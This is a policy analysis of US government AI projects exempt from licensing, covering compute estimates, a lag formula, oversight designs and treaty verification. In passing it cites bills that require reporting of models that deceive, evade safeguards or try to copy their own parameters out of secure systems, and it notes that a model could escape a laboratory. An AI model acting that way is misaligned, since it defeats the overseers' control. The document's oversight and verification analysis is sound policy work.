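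Memorandum 11 made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects the policies to become contract requirements.

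The rule is defensible because an army cannot plan an operation around software that a supplier might switch off over a moral objection or a billing dispute. Elected leaders also have more right than a company to decide which wars the country fights. The June shutdown showed the danger of depending on a supplier, although the government itself caused that interruption.

However, the rule creates a problem for licensing. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could require a developer to suspend a model everywhere, but a developer that had given up the ability to disable the army's copy could not fully comply. Congress would have to specify which duty takes priority, or direct the order to the army as well.

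Agencies can also grant waivers for suppliers they have reason to exclude. A waiver lasts at most a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The government's need for a model can evidently outweigh a dispute with its maker. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, government agencies were among those included, even though the Defense Department was still in a dispute with the company that made it.

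### The September accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also agreed to outside audits and to progress reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. These commitments cover an earlier stage of a model's development than the June restrictions, since a company can monitor a model before anyone outside has access to it.

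There is no penalty for breaking the safety commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines. Each must form a safety monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

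The task force that negotiated the dates is led by officials from some of the government agencies that use AI most. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael of the Defense Department is one of its vice chairs. Memorandum 11 directs the agencies they help run to get frontier models without delay. Only companies signed the accord, so it would not require an agency that trained its own model to hire an auditor.

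## How long a slowdown would last beside an exempt government project

A project the government built itself would probably need one to three years to catch up with companies held at a cap, according to the more realistic estimates below. If companies did the work under contract, there might be no slowdown.

### What the Energy Department could train

The Energy Department owns the largest publicly known AI computers in the US government. Its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The programme took on 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*). They cover subjects such as fusion, new materials and national security.

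Genesis has some of the parts of a frontier AI project, though it is not one. A consortium of laboratories, universities and companies is developing shared models, including "multimodal reasoning models", and software that coordinates many AI agents. A cloud service lets scientists at different laboratories train large models. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a web page from the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, describes both the consortium and the cloud service.

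Lux was the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, Amir reported in November (2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chip company AMD, and it entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The ranking is a poor guide to AI training because it tests high-precision arithmetic that AI models rarely need, and because owners of the biggest commercial AI clusters often don't enter them.

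Argonne is to get two more machines. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice will have 100,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. The department expected Equinox to arrive in 2026, but in mid-2026 Argonne still described both systems as in the early stages of development. The agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme also plans two supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026).

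Even Equinox, the smaller Argonne machine, could train a large model. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. At 40% of full speed, Equinox would perform 10^26 operations in a little over four months, and Solstice would do so in about two weeks. However, scientists expect to use these machines for other things, and a frontier developer needs many experiments for every large training run.

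The department has much less money than the companies. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put Genesis at $5 billion in July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, told Zhang that reports that his office had diverted other research funds to it were wrong, but the reports suggest that Genesis already competes with the rest of the science budget.

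Defence contracts are another source of money. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of AI. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million hours on an H100, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost $140 million to $210 million. A $200 million contract could therefore pay for a model's final training run, though not for the researchers or the earlier experiments.

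### Company computing and a pooled national project

Epoch AI calculated from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic had significantly less. The table compares OpenAI's total with the two Argonne machines, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s.

| Computing | H100 equivalents | Compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
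| --- | --- | --- |
| Equinox | 23,000 | 1.4% |
| Solstice | 230,000 | 14% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 100% |
| Worldwide, January 2026 | More than 15 million | 9 times |
| Hypothetical national project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 16 times |

The world total is from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The comparison with OpenAI is rough. OpenAI has presumably added a lot of computing since, which would make the government's share smaller. But OpenAI also uses many of its chips to serve customers, and a secret project with no customers could use nearly all of its chips for research and training, which makes the government's effective share larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for research, training and customer use, which a regulator would need for a better comparison.

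The last row is from Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025). They imagined a government project that pooled private computing and spent as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak, which would be about $122 billion or $244 billion a year in today's money. They estimated that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote in July 2025. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the country could supply it, because companies were already planning enough new gas-fired plants.

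No such project had publicly begun by December 2026, so the 2027 date now looks very optimistic. Berg and Ho mention a war over Taiwan as one possible trigger for a national project, but it would also cut off much of the supply of chips. Their more useful estimate is that pooling existing American computing under one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest single project had, without any new chips.

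The government could rent some of this computing without nationalising anything. Five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, and an agency could use the same suppliers. A cap on companies would probably make renting easier, because chips they had reserved for training would become available, and this would speed up the exempt project.

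### A formula for the lag

A simple model estimates the lag, the time the exempt project needs to catch up, from two numbers. The first is s, the project's effective compute at the start as a share of the leading company's. The second is G, the factor by which the project's effective compute grows each year. After t years the project has s × G^t of the companies' level, and it catches up when that product reaches 1. Solving for t gives:

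lag in years = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(G)

Suppose the project starts with a tenth of the leading company's effective compute and quadruples it every year. It will have 40% of the company's level after one year and will catch up after about 1.7 years.

G is the yearly growth in hardware multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. For hardware, Berg and Ho use the trend in computation for the largest training runs, which grows fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. G is therefore about 24.

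Both numbers are for rich companies in open competition, so a government project could easily grow more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, and a project that only kept its share of that stock would grow at the same rate. The table uses both hardware figures, with and without the gains in efficiency.

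| Yearly growth of the project (G) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 (hardware ×4, efficiency ×6) | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 13.5 (hardware ×2.25, efficiency ×6) | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 4 (hardware ×4, no efficiency gains) | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.25 (hardware ×2.25, no efficiency gains) | 0.9 years | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |

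The lag changes little with the starting share. A project that starts with a hundredth of the companies' effective compute has a lag only twice as long as one that starts with a tenth, because growth multiplies the compute a project already has. The growth rate matters more, and cutting G from 24 to 4 more than doubles every lag.

If a company does the exempt work under contract, with its own staff and data centres, s is close to 1 and the lag is zero. If the government pools several companies' computing, s is greater than 1 and the project is ahead from the start. The contract exemption that the Energy Department now uses for privately built reactors would allow either arrangement if Congress copied it into an AI law.

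### Kaplan's figures and the starting share

The starting share consists of both hardware and algorithms, and figures released on December 4, 2026 by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, imply that algorithms may matter more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still considered computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

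On this evidence, Equinox could have trained most of that year's Claude models in about four months each, provided that the Energy Department knew Anthropic's methods. It doesn't, as far as anyone outside knows. The starting share is therefore best split into two parts:

s = share of hardware × relative algorithmic efficiency

If the department's methods were a year behind, it would use compute one-sixth as efficiently, given the sixfold annual trend. A project with all of Solstice would start at 14% ÷ 6, or about 2% of OpenAI's effective compute at the end of 2025. Its lag would be about 1.2 years at G = 24 and 2.7 years at G = 4. With only Equinox, the lag would be 1.9 or 4.4 years. Getting the methods directly would save the Solstice project about seven months at G = 24 and more than a year at G = 4.

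The department could get the companies' methods by hiring their researchers. It could also receive their code and parameters under a law like S. 2938, in which case there would be almost no lag.

Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing sites. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more computation. He guessed that the first Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could now produce a similar model with 10^26. If these outsiders' guesses are right, Equinox's four-month run would be roughly enough for a model that was at the frontier in June 2026.

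### How fast a lone project would improve

The sixfold yearly gain in efficiency came from many companies working at once, each with large research teams and a lot of computing for experiments. A lone project would have fewer of both. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

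The exponents on labour and computing sum to one, so a project with a tenth of each makes a tenth of the progress. A sixfold yearly gain is about 2.6 doublings, and a tenth of that is about a quarter of a doubling, or 1.2-fold growth. With hardware still growing fourfold a year, G, the yearly growth factor for effective compute, would be 4.8. A project that started with a tenth of the companies' effective compute would then take 1.5 years to catch up instead of 0.7.

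This case fits a genuine government laboratory better than G = 24 does, at least at first. The calculation probably slightly underestimates the project's speed, because the project's staff and computing would grow and it could use whatever the companies still published.

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which could shorten the lag considerably. AP (2026), citing an assessment by the independent evaluator METR, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. If a project made software progress at twice the old rate, its efficiency would grow 36-fold a year. If its hardware also grew fourfold a year, a project with a tenth of the companies' effective compute would catch up in under six months.

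Whether a government project could match that depends on what caused the acceleration. METR attributed 80% of it to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half, counting the extra computing Anthropic gave its researchers. If METR is right, an agency could get much of the benefit by using the companies' best models as research assistants, and Memorandum 11 already directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt those models without delay. If Tadepalli is right, the agency would also have to buy a lot of hardware.

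Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that important methods remain secret, which is a reason to expect a government project without the companies' help to start well behind.

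A small project may also get less from the methods it does know. Some algorithms save little computation in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. This difference would hold back a university more than the Energy Department, because even Equinox is large enough for training runs at the scale where such methods work well.

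### Delays that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the project's effective compute grows smoothly from the first day, but a government would first have to appropriate money, choose a site, buy chips and recruit people. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, while engineers would normally consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. Equinox's slow progress suggests that the Energy Department's pace is closer to ordinary than to xAI's.

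Developers also have to do some steps in order. Before a very large training run, they do smaller ones to find mistakes that would be expensive at full scale. Berg and Ho cite GPT-4.5 as a model whose training took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected. The main run then takes months. So a project that started with half of the companies' effective compute would not catch up in the roughly ten weeks that the formula gives for G = 24. With a new data centre, it would probably need a year or more.

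The supply of researchers could lengthen or shorten the lag. Secret work requires security clearances, which exclude most of the foreign researchers American companies depend on, and government salaries are far lower. But a cap would leave many of the companies' researchers without frontier models to build, and a well-funded project run by a contractor could offer them competitive salaries. Once they joined, secrecy would limit whom they could consult and slow the exchange of ideas between teams.

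The effect of lost commercial revenue is harder to predict. Customers and investors pay for most frontier computing today. If a cap made future models less profitable, companies would order fewer chips. The government could then buy chips more cheaply for a year or two, but suppliers would have less money and less reason to improve them. A long cap might slow the exempt project's hardware too, unless Congress replaced a large part of the private spending, of which the $5 billion for Genesis is a tiny fraction.

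The model also assumes that the companies make no progress. A cap on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which an AI model learns to predict text, would not ensure that. Developers could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining results were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

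If the companies still improve by a factor g each year, ln(G) in the formula becomes ln(G/g). A project that starts with a tenth of the companies' effective compute and grows 24-fold a year would need 1.1 years to catch them if they still triple theirs each year, instead of 0.7. If the project grew only 4-fold a year, it would need eight years. The longer lag does not make the slowdown a success, because the companies keep advancing the frontier during that time.

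Together, the factors the formula leaves out mostly make a government-built project slower than the formula suggests. They delay a contractor much less, because it already has the staff, the data centre and the methods.

### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability", meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The commission's aim was to beat China, and it did not propose licensing companies. If Congress funded the project and also required companies to be licensed, the project would be the clearest case of an exempt one.

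Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a state project a few months earlier in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected officials to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after discovering that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading companies, and then to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI. He thought the government would inevitably become involved because advanced AI would be a decisive military technology, and a start-up could not be left in charge of it any more than it could be left in charge of nuclear weapons.

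Supporters of deeper government involvement also cite security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that frontier research is vulnerable to both espionage and sabotage. This argument would hold even if the state trained models no faster than companies do. The alleged breaches are hard to check from public evidence because both victims and spies tend to keep them secret.

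Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would begin with a pilot project, grow as the pilot proved itself, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield hopes agreements with adversaries would follow. Once the licensed companies had joined the exempt project, they would no longer compete with it, and the pace of frontier development would depend on the partners' decisions.

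The events of 2026 fit Aschenbrenner's forecast only in part. Officials did become alarmed about hacking, and they restricted commercial models and pressed agencies to adopt them. But they bought from AI companies and negotiated with them instead of taking them over. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, had predicted something like this. It accepts many of his premises about the growth and military value of AI but argues that a state takeover doesn't follow, because governments have relied on private industry for other technologies that mattered in war.

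A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* defended the comparison with nuclear weapons. The commenter argued that AI needs large computing clusters, which a state can control, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium, while electricity and the internet had no single step that a state could control. The commenter also agreed with Aschenbrenner that governments would come to treat efficient algorithms as secrets, because each one reduces the size of the cluster that a rival needs. Kaplan's figures weaken the argument about clusters but support the one about algorithms. If 10^26 operations are enough for many frontier models, the cluster is less of a bottleneck and efficient algorithms are more valuable.

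### The critics of a national race

The strongest objections concern other countries. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that saw the United States close to building it would have a strong reason to attack first. A hurried project might also lose control of technology that powerful, or give a few officials enough power to escape democratic limits. They conclude that the United States and China would both do better by cooperating, as long as each can be confident that the other isn't racing.

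Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a similar view of the Manhattan Project idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), though they trust deterrence more than cooperation. They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A huge state project would be hard to hide and would invite such sabotage.

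Their argument implies that sabotage by a rival could hold back an exempt project that no domestic regulator could stop, so the slowdown might last longer than the formula gives. Nobody would choose to rely on sabotage as a policy, and it works less well if frontier training needs fewer chips than they assumed, because a rival would have trouble finding a project the size of Equinox.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, found some benefits of a single frontier project uncertain. It would end the race between American companies, but it might make China race harder. It could be easier to guard, but it would also attract more determined spies. They decided against a single project because it would concentrate power. Several companies limit one another and the government,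 and a single project removes that check.

This argument is directly relevant to a cap with an exemption, because the policy would create a single leading project without anyone having voted for one. Companies could still sell older models, but after one to three years only the exempt project would have anything better, and the gap would widen for as long as the cap lasted.

### Whether a partial slowdown still helps

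Supporters of licensing can reply that a partial slowdown is better than none. With fewer developers at the frontier, fewer people could make a catastrophic mistake. Companies have commercial reasons to release a model before a competitor does, while a government project has no customers to lose. If it found a serious problem during training, it would lose less by stopping for six months than OpenAI or Google would. A cap would also give safety researchers a year or more to study models that were no longer changing every few months.

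A slowdown would also delay the public's access to dangerous capabilities. An exempt model that stays inside an agency can't help an ordinary criminal write malware unless someone steals it. The nuclear record supports this point. The government's exempt weapons plants built tens of thousands of warheads, and no terrorist group obtained one.

The same record is less encouraging about racing. The arsenal grew quickly without commercial competition because of pressure from the Soviet Union. A project created to beat China would have a rival from the start. Its leaders might be even less willing to pause than a company's, because they would think they were risking national defeat rather than poor quarterly results.

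Moving frontier work into a classified project would also remove the scrutiny that companies now accept. In autumn 2026, METR had enough access to Anthropic to publish its main conclusions about risk, even after redactions. Kaplan and his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, released pretraining results that companies rarely share. Anthropic has also proposed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal processes. These checks are voluntary and incomplete, but a classified project would probably have none of them unless Congress required them.

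Foreign governments would have trouble believing in the slowdown. Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement that the LessWrong users discussed, assumed that inspectors could monitor every computing site large enough to be dangerous. One user concluded from Kaplan's figures that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. An openly exempt American project would create the same difficulty even if nobody cheated. China would see that the law stopped American companies but exempted American intelligence agencies, and would have to guess what the agencies were doing.

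How much a partial slowdown helps therefore depends on the danger it is meant to reduce. A cap remains mostly effective against misuse by the public even if an exempt project continues, because the new models stay out of general circulation. It delays the risk of losing control only by the length of the government project's lag behind the companies, since a model can escape from a government laboratory as well as from a company's. A cap with an exemption could be worse than no cap for concentration of power, because it would stop everyone who might otherwise keep up with the state.

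## Ways to put government AI projects under oversight

Lawmakers could bring an exempt project under oversight in at least five ways, from a licence that covers every developer to a treaty that limits states. None of these applied to frontier training in the United States in December 2026. The military AI bills senators introduced that year deal mainly with how the Defense Department uses AI and what its suppliers must report, and none would limit the size of the models an agency can train.

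### One licence for public and private developers

Congress could write a licensing law that includes government agencies in its definition of a developer, as the 1954 Atomic Energy Act did for every agency except the Atomic Energy Commission. One regulator would then apply the same rules to a training run at Los Alamos as to one at OpenAI, and could refuse to license either.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a regulator that covers only private developers but could be adapted to oversee government projects. The proposal draws on seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants. A new institute in the Commerce Department would register high-risk models, review security plans, inspect sites and test developers' defences by trying to break in. It could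 suspend the operations of a developer that did not comply.

Inspectors would need more than security clearances to examine a secret project. The most sensitive defence work takes place in special access programmes, which approve each person individually, even those with top secret clearances. If the agency running the project controlled those approvals, it could keep the inspectors out. The law would have to give inspectors a right of entry, like the one Congress strengthened for the nuclear safety board in 2019.

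The regulator would also struggle to punish another part of the government. Congress could avoid this problem by forbidding agencies to spend money on an unlicensed training run above the threshold. An official who knowingly spends money that Congress has not made available can be prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutors have apparently never brought such a case. Budget officers and auditors still take the Act seriously, and they work inside the agencies where secret projects happen.

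This design is most likely to fail because the president appoints the regulator and might dismiss one who refused to license a favoured project. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. A regulator who expects to be dismissed for refusing will probably approve the government's applications, so the licence would constrain companies much more than agencies.

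### A safety board for defence projects

Congress could instead leave defence projects exempt from licensing and create a separate board to watch them. The obvious model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can investigate weapons plants and publish recommendations but cannot close them. An AI version would have a few members confirmed by the Senate and a technical staff with permanent access to the computers, training plans and test results.

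The nuclear board's timetable normally allows 45 days for an answer, which would be far too slow for AI training runs. Solstice, the larger of the machines planned for Argonne National Laboratory, could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations in that time. An AI board would therefore need at least the power to delay a run, perhaps for 30 days, while the Secretary of Defense answered its concerns in writing.

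Even with that power, the board could not stop a Secretary willing to sign the answer and continue. Most of its influence would have to come from Congress, because the public pressure that helps the nuclear board works poorly when the project is secret. A president could also weaken the board by leaving its seats empty. Its main advantage is that a department might accept it, since officials who would oppose a civilian veto over a weapons programme have less reason to oppose a board that only advises.

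### Waivers with a signature and an expiry date

Under a third design, the licensing law covers government projects, but a senior official can exempt one by signing a waiver that names it. The waiver expires after a fixed time, and Congress receives a copy. This would at least leave a record of who approved each exemption. No comparable record existed for years while the Army flew helicopters without broadcasting their position.

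The nearest thing to this in Congress is S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2. It covers "high-consequence" uses of AI by the Defense Department, such as help with lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the department's own networks, and autonomous weapons. Before the department deployed such a use, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm several things in writing:

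- The department had tested the application under realistic conditions and completed a legal review.
- Trained operators had clear procedures for overriding it or switching it off.
- The department had prepared for its failure.
- The application kept records good enough for a later investigation.

The Secretary of Defense would notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence application. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could instead notify them up to 48 hours after deployment.

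None of this would apply to training a frontier model. The bill defines operational deployment as use in a real military activity and excludes testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment. It also covers only the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the CIA or the Energy Department's laboratories.

S. 4656 is much stricter about autonomous weapons and does restrict their development. The department could not develop or buy them outside a short list of exceptions, mostly for defending bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. To field any other autonomous weapon, it would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The authorization would expire after three years, and before Congress considered renewing it, the Secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

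A waiver is harder to stop if it takes effect unless Congress objects than if it requires Congress's approval. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Opponents of a waiver that takes effect by default may therefore need two-thirds of both chambers to stop it. When a waiver requires approval, as Gillibrand's bill provides for autonomous weapons, its supporters have to find the votes. The bill makes that easier by limiting Senate debate to ten hours and barring amendments.

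A three-year waiver would be too long for AI training. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, a training run at the end of the waiver would achieve as much as one with about 216 times as many operations at the start. A waiver should cover one training run of a stated size, or expire within months.

If waivers expire often, renewing them becomes routine, which weakens oversight. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An official who signs the tenth waiver for a project will probably read it less carefully than the first. The armed services committees, which fund the programmes they oversee, may not object.

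Defense One (2026) reported that Senator Elise Slotkin planned to put a bill like Gillibrand's into the annual defence authorization act, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and require records of how the military chose its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Both proposals concern how the military uses AI, so they would not cover training either.

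### Licence duties that stay with the contractor

The contract exemption is the largest gap in the nuclear regime. A licensing law for AI could avoid the same gap with one sentence saying that a developer keeps all its duties whoever the customer is, and that no contract can remove them. The regulator would then treat a training run for the Air Force the same as one for a bank. The ban on removing duties by contract would rule out an exception like the one in California's SB 53.

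Congress has begun to consider a weaker version, in which contractors report to the department that hires them. Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would cover companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Defense Department and meet some further conditions. They would have to disclose who can access their models' parameters, what security they use, and any past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without instructions. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

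The deadlines for reporting incidents match those in S. 4656: 72 hours for serious security incidents such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days for dangerous flaws or worrying behaviour. Gillibrand's earlier bill would also require Congress to be told of these incidents within a week. Its list of worrying behaviour includes deception and "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". Such automation would be an early sign that a defence project was speeding up, but the company must report only behaviour it had not already disclosed to the department. If it had described the capability in its proposal, Congress might never learn of it from these reports.

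S. 4656 has one provision that could cover a model the government trained itself. The department would have to tell the armed services committees about incidents it discovered on its own, and the definition of an incident includes a model trying to copy its own parameters out of a secure system. A military laboratory would therefore have to report such an attempt, even though it would not have to report training the model.

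These bills give information to the customer, which may want the model too much to act on it, whereas the licence design sends that information to a regulator with no stake in the contract. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that is weaker than these bills, under which the department would give its AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats.

Procurement is also limited because the government would be relying on the same companies it was trying to restrain. Mitch and colleagues considered a system that authorises AI developers for federal use and concluded that very strict requirements might deter companies from taking part. A general licence avoids this problem because a company cannot escape the duties by declining federal work.

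Rules for contractors also give an agency a reason to do the work itself. The agency could hire the company's engineers and lease its data centre, and the company would no longer be the developer. This design therefore works properly only when combined with one of the first three designs.

### A limit that binds states as well as companies

Treaty drafts cover government projects more directly than domestic bills, because states are the parties and the limits apply to computers no matter who owns them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

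The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, published a more detailed plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody, including an army, could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

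The table shows how long different machines would take to reach each level at 40% of full speed.

| Hardware | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100 chips | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| Equinox (10,000 Blackwell chips) | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 4 months |
| Solstice (100,000 Blackwell chips) | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 2 weeks |

The limit on chips is the main safeguard against forbidden training runs. Weekly inspections of Equinox could miss such a run entirely, but an owner with only 16 chips would need five years to complete one. The ban's compute limit is also far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times that limit.

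Better algorithms would weaken the limit. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^24 operations would, after about two and a half years, be as capable as one trained with 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks are much more intrusive than counting chips, particularly at a weapons laboratory, where the state would be letting outsiders question its scientists.

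An executive council, starting with the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues choose this arrangement because it reflects where power lies, and few other states could resist both countries. But the two governments most likely to run exempt projects would then decide what counted as a violation, and they could agree to excuse each other.

Haydn Belfield suggests a more gradual approach, in which an international agency would check national rules and only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. He compares the import agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is an awkward model for overseeing government projects, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and those states accept inspections of their civilian facilities only voluntarily. Refusing chips would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the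 United States, whose companies design them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model, since it bans the weapons for every member and opens military sites to inspection. But the 1998 law that implements it in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Senators asked to approve an AI treaty would probably want the same clause. If they got it, domestic law would create the exemption that negotiators had kept out of the treaty.

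### How a secret training run could be found

A government that wanted to carry out a run of 10^26 operations in secret over a year would need about 7,900 H100 chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16, the chips would cost roughly $250 million, which a classified budget could cover. A year-long run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would need about 80 chips, costing about $2.5 million.

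Chip records are the best place to look, because very few companies can make the hardware. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the nuclear goods under export control has six to 59 manufacturers. Manufacturers could report every sale to a registry, and inspectors could check that the chips were still at their registered locations. Chips already sold are the difficulty, because the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 and the secret project would need about one in 1,900 of them. A domestic regulator has an easier task than a foreign one, since it can demand purchase records from its own government's agencies and their suppliers.

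Inspectors could identify large sites by their power use, but not small ones. With servers and cooling, 7,900 H100s would draw around 11 megawatts. That would stand out at a warehouse but not at Oak Ridge, where one existing supercomputer uses more than 20. The 80-chip run would use about as much electricity as a small supermarket. Meter readings also cannot distinguish training from scientific simulation or from running a finished model for users.

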